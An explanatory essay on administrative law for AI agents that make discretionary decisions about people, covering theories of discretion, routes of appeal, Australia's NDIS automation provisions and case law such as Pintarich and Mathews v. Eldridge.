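# AI agents with discretionary power over people, and what happens when their decisions cannot be reviewed or appealed

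## What does it mean to give an AI agent discretion, and what is an appeal?

Public agencies and companies decide who gets a benefit, who loses a licence and whose account stays open. Administrative law governs how public agencies make such decisions and how other bodies may correct them. Software has helped make these decisions for decades. Australian law has let computer programs make social security decisions since 2001. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Australian Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of federal legislation that authorise automated decision-making of some kind. Most of the federal government's systems were fairly simple, such as a program that calculates a payment from a formula in the statute.

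An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions with legal or practical effect, with little or no human approval of each step. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the agent and in whose name it decides. When a deployer lets an agent decide about a person, it matters how much choice the agent has and who can change the result afterwards. Lawyers have long debated both questions about human officials, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI agents too.

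### Discretion

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, gave a much-used definition of discretion in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Officials have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them "free to make a choice among possible courses of action or inaction" (quoted in Christie, *An Essay on Discretion*, 1986). Inaction counts, so a caseworker who never opens a file has exercised discretion. Because Davis refers to effective limits, his definition also covers the power an unchecked official has in practice to refuse people payments that the law entitles them to. A narrower definition is more useful for judging whether a decision was right. In this sense, discretion is the freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes, as opposed to applying a rule that fixes the outcome.

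Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) illustrate the contrast with two imaginary benefit laws in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney to an Australian Senate committee. Under one, people qualify if a particular database lists them as citizens. A clerk or a program can look up the name, and nothing else affects the answer. Under the other, the benefit goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Citizenship can still be looked up, but someone has to judge how likely the person is to become poor, and two careful people with the same file could disagree.

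Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), draws the same line for officials who commission new laws. Its examples of judgement include whether someone is a "fit and proper person", whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" and whether to grant a licence. Once an official has judged that a person made reasonable efforts, the law may leave no choice about whether to pay them, whereas a power to grant a licence can leave a choice even after all the facts are known. It is still sensible to group these examples, because the law may allow more than one answer in each case.

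Suppose a city runs a hardship fund. Under the city's ordinance, the fund may pay residents up to $600 a month if they are in serious hardship and have made reasonable efforts to find other help. It may also cut a payment when circumstances change. The city has put an AI agent in charge of these decisions. A woman who owes two months' rent applies after her employer halves her shifts. The agent refuses her application because it concludes that she never asked her landlord for a payment plan and so did not make reasonable efforts to find other help. In fact, she had asked by telephone, and she mentioned this in her cover letter.

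A rule settles whether she is a resident. Hardship and reasonable efforts call for judgement, and the amount, anywhere up to $600, is a choice. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) separated three things that people mean by discretion. The first is that an official cannot apply the standards mechanically and has to use judgement, as with "reasonable efforts". The second is that no other official can review and reverse the decision. Dworkin's example was a baseball umpire whose call at second base the head umpire has no power to replace. The third is that no standards from the relevant authority bind the official, which would be true of the fund if the ordinance told it to pay whomever it liked. Dworkin called the first two senses weak and the third strong.

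Whether a decision involves judgement is separate from whether it is final. A database check is final if nobody will correct the database, while a judgement about hardship can be open to several layers of appeal. Christie describes how another legal scholar, Maurice Rosenberg, treated the finality of trial judges' decisions as "a right to be wrong without incurring reversal". One of Rosenberg's illustrations was a 1961 college football game between Syracuse and Notre Dame, in which the officials wrongly allowed Notre Dame a second try at a field goal after time had run out. The kick succeeded and Notre Dame won 17–15. Everyone agreed that the officials had made a mistake, but the score stood.

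Christie also finds a flaw in Dworkin's scheme. Dworkin first claims that discretion makes sense only where someone decides subject to standards set by an authority, but then describes a strong discretion without any such standards. Christie replaces standards with accountability as the condition for discretion. A man who marries against all his own declared criteria may have chosen badly, but nobody says he abused his discretion, because he doesn't have to justify the choice to anyone. By the same reasoning, an official who answers to no one has power but not discretion. This point about usage cannot settle whether unreviewable power is ever justified, but it explains why any account of an agent's discretion soon has to address who can challenge the agent's decisions.

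Davis wanted governments to eliminate unnecessary discretion and to confine the rest with rules, structure it by making the process open, and check it through supervision and review. An appeal is a check in this sense. In *Culp*, a review of the book, the sociologist Reiss (1970) found the proposals reasonable but complained that Davis offered no evidence that injustice came from missing rules and checks, or that adding them would produce justice. Reiss added that rules can themselves create arbitrary discretion. In 1969, computers were used at the rule-bound end of public administration. Reiss quoted Davis on old-age and survivors' claims at the US Social Security Administration, where the answers were so settled that "computers do most of the work".

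### From rules engines to agents

The kind of software Davis had in mind is now called a rules engine. People write every condition in advance in the form "if this, then that". The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment that an agency must approve for anyone over 18. The program works out the applicant's age from identity documents and approves the payment if the applicant is over 18. A rules engine could check residence for the hardship fund, but it could handle "reasonable efforts" only if someone first turned the phrase into a list of requirements, such as three written requests to other charities. An applicant who had telephoned instead would then fail, whatever her reasons.

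A scoring model works from past cases. In the Department's example, a statute requires payment for charitable purposes, and a machine-learning system infers from earlier applications and decisions whether a new application fits, so nobody has to define "charitable". The output in effect measures how closely the application resembles those officials approved before. The model can therefore inherit their biases, and the Department warns that even its programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. A typical scoring model also uses the same fixed set of inputs for everyone. If the city's form has no box for telephone calls to landlords, those calls don't affect the score.

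The newer agents run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and which can follow instructions in ordinary prose. The city can give such an agent the ordinance, the staff guidance and the woman's letter as written. With the right software connections, the agent can also look up her rent account, email her a question, write a letter with reasons, and release or withhold the money. It can work with a word like "reasonable" without anyone first turning the standard into a checklist, because its training text contains many uses of that word, in contracts, court judgments and everyday arguments, and the model can relate those patterns of use to the facts of her case.

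That is a real change in what software can attempt, but an answer in the right form may still be a bad answer. A language model can respond differently when the same facts are worded differently, and the reasons it gives are not reliable evidence of what produced the outcome. Brennan and colleagues go further, holding that systems built on patterns in data, however sophisticated, can rarely assess individual circumstances with nuance. They state this as a general proposition, without test results for language models. The claim fits scoring models better, since those may never receive the letter. The agent in the example did receive the letter but still got the telephone call wrong.

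A human in the loop is someone who must approve a system's decision, or can stop it, before it takes effect. Adding such a person does not necessarily change much. The Attorney-General's Department describes arrangements in which the computer recommends a decision and an official signs it without significant analysis of the data. Brennan and colleagues hold that human involvement makes a process less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. An automated decision is therefore one made without meaningful human involvement, even if an official routinely signs it, and whether it comes from fixed rules, a statistical model or an AI agent.

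Someone must still be legally responsible for the decision. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies that a law authorising automated decisions must identify a responsible person by title, usually a minister or the head of the agency. It says such laws typically treat the computer's decision as that person's own. If the city follows the same practice, the refusal is legally the decision of the hardship fund's director, and the woman has someone to appeal against.

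### One refusal, five routes

In everyday speech an appeal is any request that someone look at a decision again with a view to changing it. The law divides such requests by who does the looking. Internal review is reconsideration by the body that made the decision. External review is examination by a body independent of it, such as a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman. The powers on each route vary between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

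| Route | Who decides | What they can change | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Another official of the same body | The whole decision | The person affected |
| Merits review | Usually an independent tribunal | The whole decision, including by substituting a new one | The person affected, where a statute gives the right |
| Judicial review | A court | Whether the decision stands; the agency usually decides again | Someone whom the decision has injured |
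| Ombudsman complaint | An independent investigator | Usually nothing directly; the ombudsman recommends | The person affected, and often the ombudsman unprompted |
| Civil suit | A court | Who bears the loss, through an award of money | Someone with a recognised legal claim |

The woman begins by requesting an internal review by letter. A second official reads the file, finds the sentence about the telephone call and can grant the payment. This is the quickest way to correct the mistake, provided that someone actually reads the file. If the city instead runs the same agent on the same documents, the agent may miss the call again for the same reason.

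If the official upholds the refusal, the applicant can go to a tribunal for merits review, in which the tribunal considers whether the decision was the right one. (Some internal reviews do the same, and Australian lawyers call this "internal merits review".) The tribunal can hear her in person, take the landlord's evidence and decide for itself whether one telephone call amounted to reasonable efforts. In Australia, its aim is to reach the "correct or preferable" decision, which means the correct one where the law allows one answer and the preferable one where it allows several. If the tribunal thinks she should have $400 a month, it can order that amount.

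In judicial review, a court decides whether the decision was lawful. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains how this works under the US Administrative Procedure Act. The Act binds federal agencies, and a city would answer under state law, but we can suppose that the courts reviewing this city's decisions apply the same tests. The woman must show an injury that she can trace to the refusal and that a ruling would probably remedy. The refusal must end the agency's process and have legal consequences. The court will not substitute its own judgement for the agency's, but it can set aside a decision as arbitrary if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". Overlooking the call might meet that test. The court also judges the decision only on the reasons that the agency gave for it, so the city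 cannot defend the refusal in court with a better reason than the one its agent printed. If she wins, the case usually goes back to the fund, which may then consider the call, find it insufficient and lawfully refuse her again.

An ombudsman looks for bad administration in general, usually without charge. This one might find that the agent regularly overlooks facts in covering letters, and recommend that the city reopen every refusal since the spring. The strength of this route is that it can address many files at once. Brennan and colleagues recount that in 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found a department's cancellation of income support unlawful. But the city is usually free to decline an ombudsman's recommendation.

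By now the landlord has evicted her, and a civil suit is the only route meant to compensate her for the loss. It is also the hardest to use against a refused benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can sue the US federal government only where Congress has waived its immunity. The waiver in the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover money damages, but a separate statute allows them for certain wrongs that agency employees commit in the course of their work. Even if she won, she would be paid for the harm, but the refusal would stand.

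When a company closes an account, the customer has fewer ways to challenge the decision than if a US government agency had made it. The Administrative Procedure Act applies only to authorities of the US government. The customer can usually complain through the company's own process and perhaps sue for breach of contract.

### How a route can be missing

A US statute can bar judicial review of a type of decision, although courts presume that Congress wants review and require clear evidence to the contrary. In rare cases, courts also decline review because a statute is so broad that there is "no law to apply". If the ordinance had told the fund to pay anyone it chose, the woman's lawyer would have had little to measure the refusal against. So discretion in Dworkin's strong sense can also make a decision final.

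There may also be no appeal because nobody created one. Merits review exists only where a legislature has given a tribunal the power, and a city council that sets up a hardship fund in a hurry may not think of it. Even when a decision can be reviewed, the steps leading to it may not be. The Attorney-General's Department explains that Australian courts generally treat only the final determination of a matter as a "decision", not the conclusions reached along the way. If one system found that the woman had not made reasonable efforts, and an official then refused her because of that finding, she might have no separate right to challenge the finding. The Department accepts that some automated steps affect the outcome so much that they may need the same safeguards as the decision itself.

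An appeal can also be available but too expensive or too slow to help. Brennan and colleagues expect that most people will lack the knowledge or resources to seek review, and that those who do seek it will already have suffered the harm. Hiring a lawyer makes no financial sense when $600 a month is at stake, and a hearing in the autumn comes too late to help with rent due in June.

The last possibility is that a reviewer hears the appeal but cannot change the result. Brennan and colleagues feared this for Australia's disability scheme, where planned rules would have allowed the tribunal only to order another assessment. In the city, the tribunal could agree with the woman about the telephone call but could only tell the agent to run again.

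A decision is final if no outside body can change it at the request of the person affected. If the city offers only internal review and an ombudsman who can recommend changes but not make them, the agent's refusal is final in this sense, even though the woman has two chances to complain.

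## Where do AI agents already decide about people, and who can appeal?

In August 2026 Australia's parliament authorised computers to make discretionary decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. The scheme pays out more than 50 billion Australian dollars a year for support such as personal care, equipment and home modifications for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's briefing for members of parliament, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

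The new disability support law describes a kind of program that is much closer to a rules engine than to an AI agent. The bigger change to people's appeals comes from a separate reform, due to start in 2027, to how the scheme calculates each person's funding.

### Turning a judgement into a rule

The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026. The House of Representatives amended it on 1 July and the Senate on 18 August. Parliament passed it on 19 August and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to the scheme's notice to participants (NDIS, 2026). The Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the automation provisions clause by clause, including the House's amendments. It predates the Senate's amendments, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*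 (2026) summarises those and lists none on automation.

Under these provisions, the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, may arrange in writing for a computer program to take "administrative action". The term covers making all or part of a decision and refusing to make one, including when this involves exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. "State of mind" here refers to the requirement in many statutes that an official be "satisfied" of something before acting. For instance, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that the right person made it, in the right form and on time, all of which a program can check.

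Before a program can make any judgement of this kind, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" that lists, for each judgement, circumstances in which the answer must always be the same. The chief executive must be satisfied that each circumstance is objective enough for a program to detect. In the memorandum's schematic example, the answer is yes if A, B, C or D is present and no if E, F, G or H is present, and a case that fits none of them goes to a human. In a more practical example, a program approves a claim for equipment because the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

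If the hardship fund used its list only to accept people with three written requests to charities, and sent everyone else to an official, the woman who telephoned her landlord would get a human decision. If the fund also used the list to refuse anyone with fewer than three, no official would see her letter. The protection therefore depends heavily on how cautiously someone drafts the conditions for refusal.

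An agent that reads a letter and weighs its contents does not fit this design well, because nobody can state beforehand which facts will lead to which outcome. An agency might still argue that a language model can detect an objective circumstance, such as whether a therapist's report recommends a wheelchair, and that the fixed rule then determines the outcome. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument.

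Brennan and colleagues objected in May that an internal document was too weak a safeguard against automated discretion, because parliament cannot veto it the way it can veto ordinary regulations. They wanted the Act itself to say that computers should generally not exercise discretion, except where the result clearly benefits the person. Parliament did not go that far, but the House added a duty to publish each proposed instrument on the agency's website seven days before the chief executive makes it. People will therefore have a week to read the proposed rules and argue for changes, but no power to block them.

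### What computers may decide now, and what may come later

The law names four provisions that the chief executive may automate straight away. One allows a program to sort supports into groups in existing plans, and the other three concern payments. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, many already with the help of computers. The government justifies the new power by saying that people could not handle that volume by hand and that the automated process needs a clear legal basis. A program might reject a claim because it arrived too late or would take someone over the limit in their plan. If a person has overspent because someone defrauded them, a human would probably decide whether to pay more.

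These systems are already in use, and the government says they apply fixed rules. They can still hurt people, for example by rejecting a claim and leaving a carer unpaid. Brennan and colleagues pointed out that every example of automation in the bill's original memorandum was a rejection, and they thought human oversight mattered most for rejections. The revised memorandum adds the equipment approval described above but keeps the automatic rejections.

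The minister may add further provisions by legislative instrument, which parliament can disallow. If a provision involves judgement, the minister must be satisfied that automating it is appropriate. The government is considering automated checks of applicants' age and residency, and it expects computers to at least help officials set budgets under the new method. It left both out of the Act because it had not yet worked out how the systems would operate from end to end.

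Brennan and colleagues saw this as a reason to wait. They argued that if the government could not yet show that a system works, parliament should not hand over the power to authorise it, a power that in theory extends to every decision in the scheme. There is a practical case for the government's approach, since amending an Act for each new system would be slow. But each addition will reach parliament as a single instrument that it can only accept or reject, and the word "appropriate" gives it little to test the minister's judgement against.

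### Who can replace a computer's decision?

The law treats the program's actions as the chief executive's own. The chief executive may substitute a new decision if satisfied that the program's decision is not the "correct or preferable" one. The new decision can take effect from the date of the old one, so a person wrongly refused in March need not lose the months since. For someone whose file contained wrong data, this could repair the whole loss.

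Only the chief executive can use this power, however. The chief executive can delegate the scheme's other powers to staff, but the Act expressly forbids delegating those over automation. The government wants the person at the top to answer for the ethical, legal and practical effects of the software. Brennan and colleagues, who describe the person affected as a "supplicant", expect the restriction to weaken accountability instead, because an official who notices a plainly wrong decision cannot replace it under this power, requests will pile up in one office, and the chief executive has no duty to consider them.

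If computers decided all 660,000 daily claims and just one in 10,000 led to a request for substitution, the chief executive would face 66 requests a day. One person could not properly look into that many, so staff would have to prepare the answers. The chief executive would mostly sign them, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the power of substitution at the top.

Substitution is separate from the ordinary right of review, which the Act leaves in place. People can challenge a computer's decision if they could have challenged the same decision by a human official. They go first to internal review and then to the Administrative Review Tribunal, Australia's federal tribunal for merits review. Brennan and colleagues feared that internal review might fail because the scheme's law bars decision-makers from reviewing decisions they were involved in, and the chief executive now counts as having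 made every automated one. According to the Australian Parliament's memorandum, a specific clause allows the chief executive to review such decisions personally.

The Act creates no new review rights, though, so a type of action that carried no right to merits review when people performed it still carries none when it is automated. The affected person can complain to the agency, hope that the chief executive steps in, or go to court, which is rarely worth the cost in a dispute over a week's care.

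Two clauses limit what a court challenge could achieve. The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do, and if the law already requires notice of a decision, the notice must mention that a computer made it. But failing to do either does not invalidate the decision. The government wanted to prevent one missed test or defective letter from casting doubt on thousands of payments, which is a reasonable worry in a system that pays carers' wages. A court can still find a decision unlawful on other grounds through judicial review, but a person cannot overturn it simply by showing that the agency neglected its duty to check the software.

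Brennan and colleagues had also asked for explanations of automated decisions, independent testing with published error rates, and an outside body to oversee the agency's procedures. The agency promises independent assurance and audits that report to its own senior managers. Its annual report must describe the kinds of computer decisions the chief executive found to be wrong and the kinds the chief executive replaced, but it need not give the number of either. Readers therefore may not learn how many people an error affected.

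An independent review will examine how the changes affect review and appeal rights, among other things. The government's memorandum ties the timing of this review to another that must begin in October 2027, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) gives the date as 2029.

The Senate strengthened some protections outside the automation provisions. If the agency fails to decide within 90 days whether to reassess someone's plan, the law now treats the request as refused, so the person can seek a review instead of waiting indefinitely. The agency must also tell participants that they owe a debt and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. These duties matter in a country where Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme, left people unable to work out how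 the government had calculated their alleged debts.

### A tribunal that can check the sum but not change the formula

The planned limits on the tribunal come from a different part of the reform and do not depend on AI. An official now decides which supports in a person's plan are reasonable and necessary, and the tribunal can make that judgement afresh. Under the government's "new framework planning", an assessor will interview the person and complete a standard support needs assessment. A method set out in rules will convert the results into a total budget, which an official will approve. The start date has slipped from mid-2026 to 1 April 2027. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Securing the future of the NDIS for future generations participant FAQs* (2026) promised consultation from the second half of 2026, so the details may still change.

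Official accounts of participants' appeal rights have been hard to reconcile. In October 2024 the Department of Social Services (2024) stated that "all aspects" of a decision to approve a person's supports would be reviewable under both the old and the new planning. But in December 2025 the agency's executives told a Senate hearing that, in most cases, participants would no longer be able to appeal to any outside body about their total funding, as Lyons (2025) reported in the Guardian article *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*. The tribunal would have no authority to alter a plan or restore money. When senators asked how this could happen without a new law, Robyn Shannon, a deputy secretary in the health department, confirmed that parliament had passed the necessary legislation the year before, according to CathNews. The limits therefore predate the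 August 2026 Act, although that Act prepares for the new planning.

A month after the hearing, the government published the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), which maintains that the tribunal's role in law "does not change". The tribunal will still decide in the original official's place, with the same powers. It can consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs accurately and whether the official applied the budget method correctly. It can also arrange a full or partial replacement assessment.

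Both accounts can be true, because a tribunal on merits review has only the powers of the official whose decision it reviews. If the official can no longer choose the amount, neither can the tribunal. Suppose an assessor correctly records that a man needs help to shower every day, but the budget method funds help on only five days a week. The tribunal could find the assessment accurate and the arithmetic correct, and still have no power to add the other two days. The August Act expressly allows this kind of result, providing that the amount in the method may be lower than the actual cost of a support and that the method may cap spending on particular supports.

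If the assessor had missed his need for help altogether, he would be better placed, because he could ask for a replacement assessment, which would lead to a new budget. But asking for one is risky, since it could reduce his assessed needs as well as increase them. It is also unclear whether the tribunal could calculate the new budget itself. Brennan and colleagues expect it to be able only to order another assessment, whereas the department's account of its powers suggests that it could also apply the method to the new results. In either case, it could not set a different amount on the grounds that the formula gave this particular man too little.

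The government's case for the change is that current planning has no standard way to record what people need, officials make inconsistent decisions, more cases end up at the tribunal, and the process is difficult, costly and slow. These are serious faults. Two people with the same needs should not receive very different budgets because they met different officials, and those who appeal successfully may be those with the energy to try. The government also wants to hold the scheme's projected spending to around $55 billion by 2030, instead of more than $70 billion.

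However, the record of appeals suggests that participants have much to lose. Brennan and colleagues report that the tribunal's new cases against the agency rose by 77% in the 2024–25 financial year, and that 73% of cases ended with a change to the agency's decision. Some of those changes may reflect the inconsistency that the government wants to remove. But a formula will also produce some wrong amounts, especially for people whose disabilities combine in unusual ways, and a tribunal bound by the same formula cannot correct them.

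There is also a dispute over whether the new planning is automated. The assessment uses a questionnaire-based tool called I-CAN. An agency spokesperson denied that it was an automated system because trained assessors would carry out the interviews. Brennan and colleagues call it "the very definition" of one, since staff could not amend the resulting plan and could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. Each side is describing a different stage. Assessors use their judgement in deciding what goes into the tool, so humans are meaningfully involved at that stage, but after that no person has discretion over how much money the recorded needs produce. I-CAN is not an AI agent, and a human official will still approve the budget. However, experts have warned that nobody has tested the tool on a wide enough range of disabilities, which makes it riskier to take away an official's power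 to depart from it.

### The aged-care tool that assessors must accept

In July 2024, Australia's federal health department introduced the Integrated Assessment Tool, which helps determine how much funding an older person receives for care. A human assessor visits the person but must accept the outcome the tool generates, so the decisions are automated, although the tool is assessment software and not an agent.

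People can ask for a review, and 834 requests had come in by March 2026, according to evidence Brennan and colleagues collected. Demand for help from advocacy services had risen by 50% since the tool's introduction. To work out how often the tool is wrong, we would also need to know how many people it had assessed and how many reviews succeeded. A low number of requests could also mean that frail people do not know they can ask. By April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman had opened an investigation, which was still under way when Brennan and colleagues wrote at the end of May.

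An assessor who could correct an obvious mistake during the visit would spare the person a review and the wait for the right care.

### Programmes outside Australia

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government services to agentic AI, which is far broader than anything in the Australian law. Both licence renewals and benefit refusals could count towards that half, and the target does not specify which decisions an agent may make alone, who may override it or where a person can appeal.

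In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurer for older and some disabled people, began a programme called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before Medicare pays for them. Under the design that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services published in 2025, software may help to approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation against payment. A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it with more evidence. If the doctor provides the treatment anyway and Medicare refuses to pay, the usual Medicare appeals apply.

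This has a human check the decisions that harm people, as Brennan and colleagues wanted. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician who is supposed to check the software works for a business that gains from refusals.

Workers on private platforms can also face automated decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. The software was an older kind than today's agents. The drivers could challenge the decisions in court, but by then they had already lost the work, and for some of them the court was in a foreign country.

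## When does the law allow discretion to be delegated or left unreviewed?

A legislature usually gives a power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister, a board or the director of a fund. If the city's ordinance makes the hardship fund's director responsible for deciding who gets money, it is unclear whether the director may legally leave those decisions to an AI agent. The courts developed most of the relevant rules for delegation to human subordinates and have rarely had to apply them to software.

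### Who may use the power?

An office-holder given a power by the legislature may not pass it on without authority to do so. Lawyers call this the rule against sub-delegation. The English Court of Appeal applied it in *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953). A local board had left its power to discipline dockers to a port manager, who suspended a group of London dockers. The court held that the suspensions had no legal effect, because discipline resembled judging and the board had to do it itself.

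If courts applied this rule to every power, a large ministry could hardly function. The same court had dealt with that problem in Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943). A wartime regulation let a minister requisition property, and an assistant secretary in the ministry used it to take over Carltona's factory. The company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene answered that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person. The case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* quotes him as adding that "the decision of such an official is, of course, the decision of the minister".

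Lord Greene also relied on the fact that a minister answers to Parliament for what officials do, and even for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it. A minister could answer for a badly chosen program in the same way. But an AI agent fits poorly into a chain of command in which civil servants can warn a superior that a refusal looks wrong and face discipline for careless work. An English court might treat the agent as a tool that an official uses, in which case Carltona covers the official, but that argument gets weaker the less the official does.

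An English council would have a further difficulty, because Carltona concerns ministers. Councils rely on the Local Government Act 1972, which lets them delegate to committees, officers and other councils, and an AI agent is none of these.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took on a project about automated decisions by public bodies in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025). It considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. New Zealand's government asked its own Law Commission for a similar review in April 2026, according to the Commission's announcement, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

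US courts generally presume that a federal agency may delegate to its own staff. In United States Telecom Association v. FCC (2004), a federal appeals court refused to extend that presumption to outsiders, which could matter if an agency pays a company to run the AI model that makes its decisions. In *United States*, a survey of the country's law, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) found no national legislation that explicitly gives public bodies a legal basis for using AI, although presidential directives encourage it.

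### Policies are lawful, closed minds are not

Even the right decision-maker can misuse a discretion by refusing to exercise it. English courts say that an authority must not "fetter" its discretion by following its own rule so rigidly that it ignores the case in front of it. Public Law Project's *Law Commission Consultation Response* (2021) counts this ban and the ban on undue delegation among the limits that public law already sets.

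The leading case is British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1970). The ministry could give grants towards the cost of industrial equipment, but its policy was to give nothing for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at just under £20 each, and it lost its challenge to the policy. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many applications may develop a policy precise enough to call a rule, provided that it will still listen to anyone with something new to say. The ministry had listened to British Oxygen before keeping to its policy.

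A rules engine that refuses everyone without three written requests for help would break the ban on fettering discretion, unless a statute authorised the fixed answer, as Australia's new disability law does for judgements it assigns to computers. An AI agent that reads letters could do better, since it can consider an argument that nobody anticipated. But the city could remove that advantage with a one-line instruction, such as to disregard any effort the applicant cannot document, and applicants would probably never see it. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists a "loss of responsiveness to individual circumstances" among the risks of digital government, and the ban on fettering is the existing doctrine that addresses this risk most directly.

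### Did anyone decide?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax dispute, the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter was a decision at all. The letter was produced by a simple program that filled in templates for bulk letters.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An official with the legal power to waive it discussed payment by telephone, then typed some details into a template. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by the end of January 2015, a figure "inclusive of" interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the office decided to waive only a small part of the interest.

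All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then performing an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but the official had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He had thought about the payment date but had put off the question of interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

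Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that the official had real authority and was doing his ordinary job, and that nothing in the letter would have warned Pintarich of a mistake. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates and then signs without noticing a transcription error. If officials could disown such a letter by describing what they had privately thought, nobody could safely rely on one. He added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers already make many decisions without human thought.

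The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted that they would be. The court also refused to let Pintarich argue, at that late stage, that the letter bound the office as a contract or a promise. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) called this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision.

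For AI agents, Kerr has the better argument. Under the majority's view, a city could withdraw any generous letter its agent had sent by showing that no human had thought about it, which would be true of nearly every letter the agent wrote. A refusal might not count as a decision either, leaving the applicant with nothing to appeal, though she could ask a court to make the fund decide. The majority left some room for implied decisions under statutes that grant rights of review, because it distinguished earlier cases that had found them without rejecting those cases.

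A statute can avoid most of this trouble by treating a program's output as the official's own decision, as Australian laws on automation typically do. In *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, Jobberns and Guihot (2024) found 35 Australian statutes that let computers make decisions. Most of these statutes allow it for any purpose for which the named official may make decisions. Jobberns and Guihot read this wording to include discretionary decisions, although a government advisory council had recommended in 2004 that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved. They also found that parliament passed most of these clauses with little or no debate.

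Such a clause gives the affected person something to challenge, but it does not ensure that anyone considered the case.

### A hearing before the money stops

The U.S. Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Due process is the procedure the government owes someone before or after deciding against them, mainly notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker.

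The Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that New York City had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because people who depend on welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait for one. The city had let them respond in writing beforehand, but offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Court did not think written argument was enough, partly because many recipients could not write effectively. Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, and to present evidence in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense. An impartial official had to base the decision on evidence from the hearing and explain the result. Justice Black warned in dissent that governments would respond by investigating people exhaustively before paying them anything.

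The Court took a more flexible approach in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). George Eldridge had received federal disability payments until officials concluded, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that his disability had ended. He could answer in writing beforehand and have a full hearing later. The Court found this sufficient. To decide what procedure a government owes, it weighed three factors:

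1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court gave Eldridge's interest less weight than a welfare recipient's because disability payments did not depend on poverty. It also thought that medical reports left less room for error than disputes about a person's character or conduct. This second point would not help the city much, because a written file can mislead on a question like "reasonable efforts".

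Courts weigh these factors only when a person has an interest that due process protects. In Castle Rock v. Gonzales (2005), the Court repeated that people have no protected property interest in a benefit that officials may grant or refuse at their discretion. A current recipient whose payments the ordinance protects from arbitrary cuts therefore has a reasonable claim, but a new applicant to a fund that "may" pay her has a much weaker one. Broader discretion can thus reduce both the procedure that the Constitution requires and the standards that a court can apply.

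### The sum for the hardship fund

Suppose that due process does apply, and that the agent makes 100,000 decisions a year. Of these, 3,000 (3%) are wrong refusals, each of which costs the person $4,000. The city is considering a human review of every decision, which would correct one third of the wrong refusals and save 1,000 people a total of $4 million. That comes to $40 per decision, so on these figures alone, the review is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

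That would probably pay for less than an hour of an official's time. But the city could spend more on each file if it reviewed only refusals. If there were 20,000 refusals and reviewers still found the same 1,000 mistakes, the city could spend up to $200 per file.

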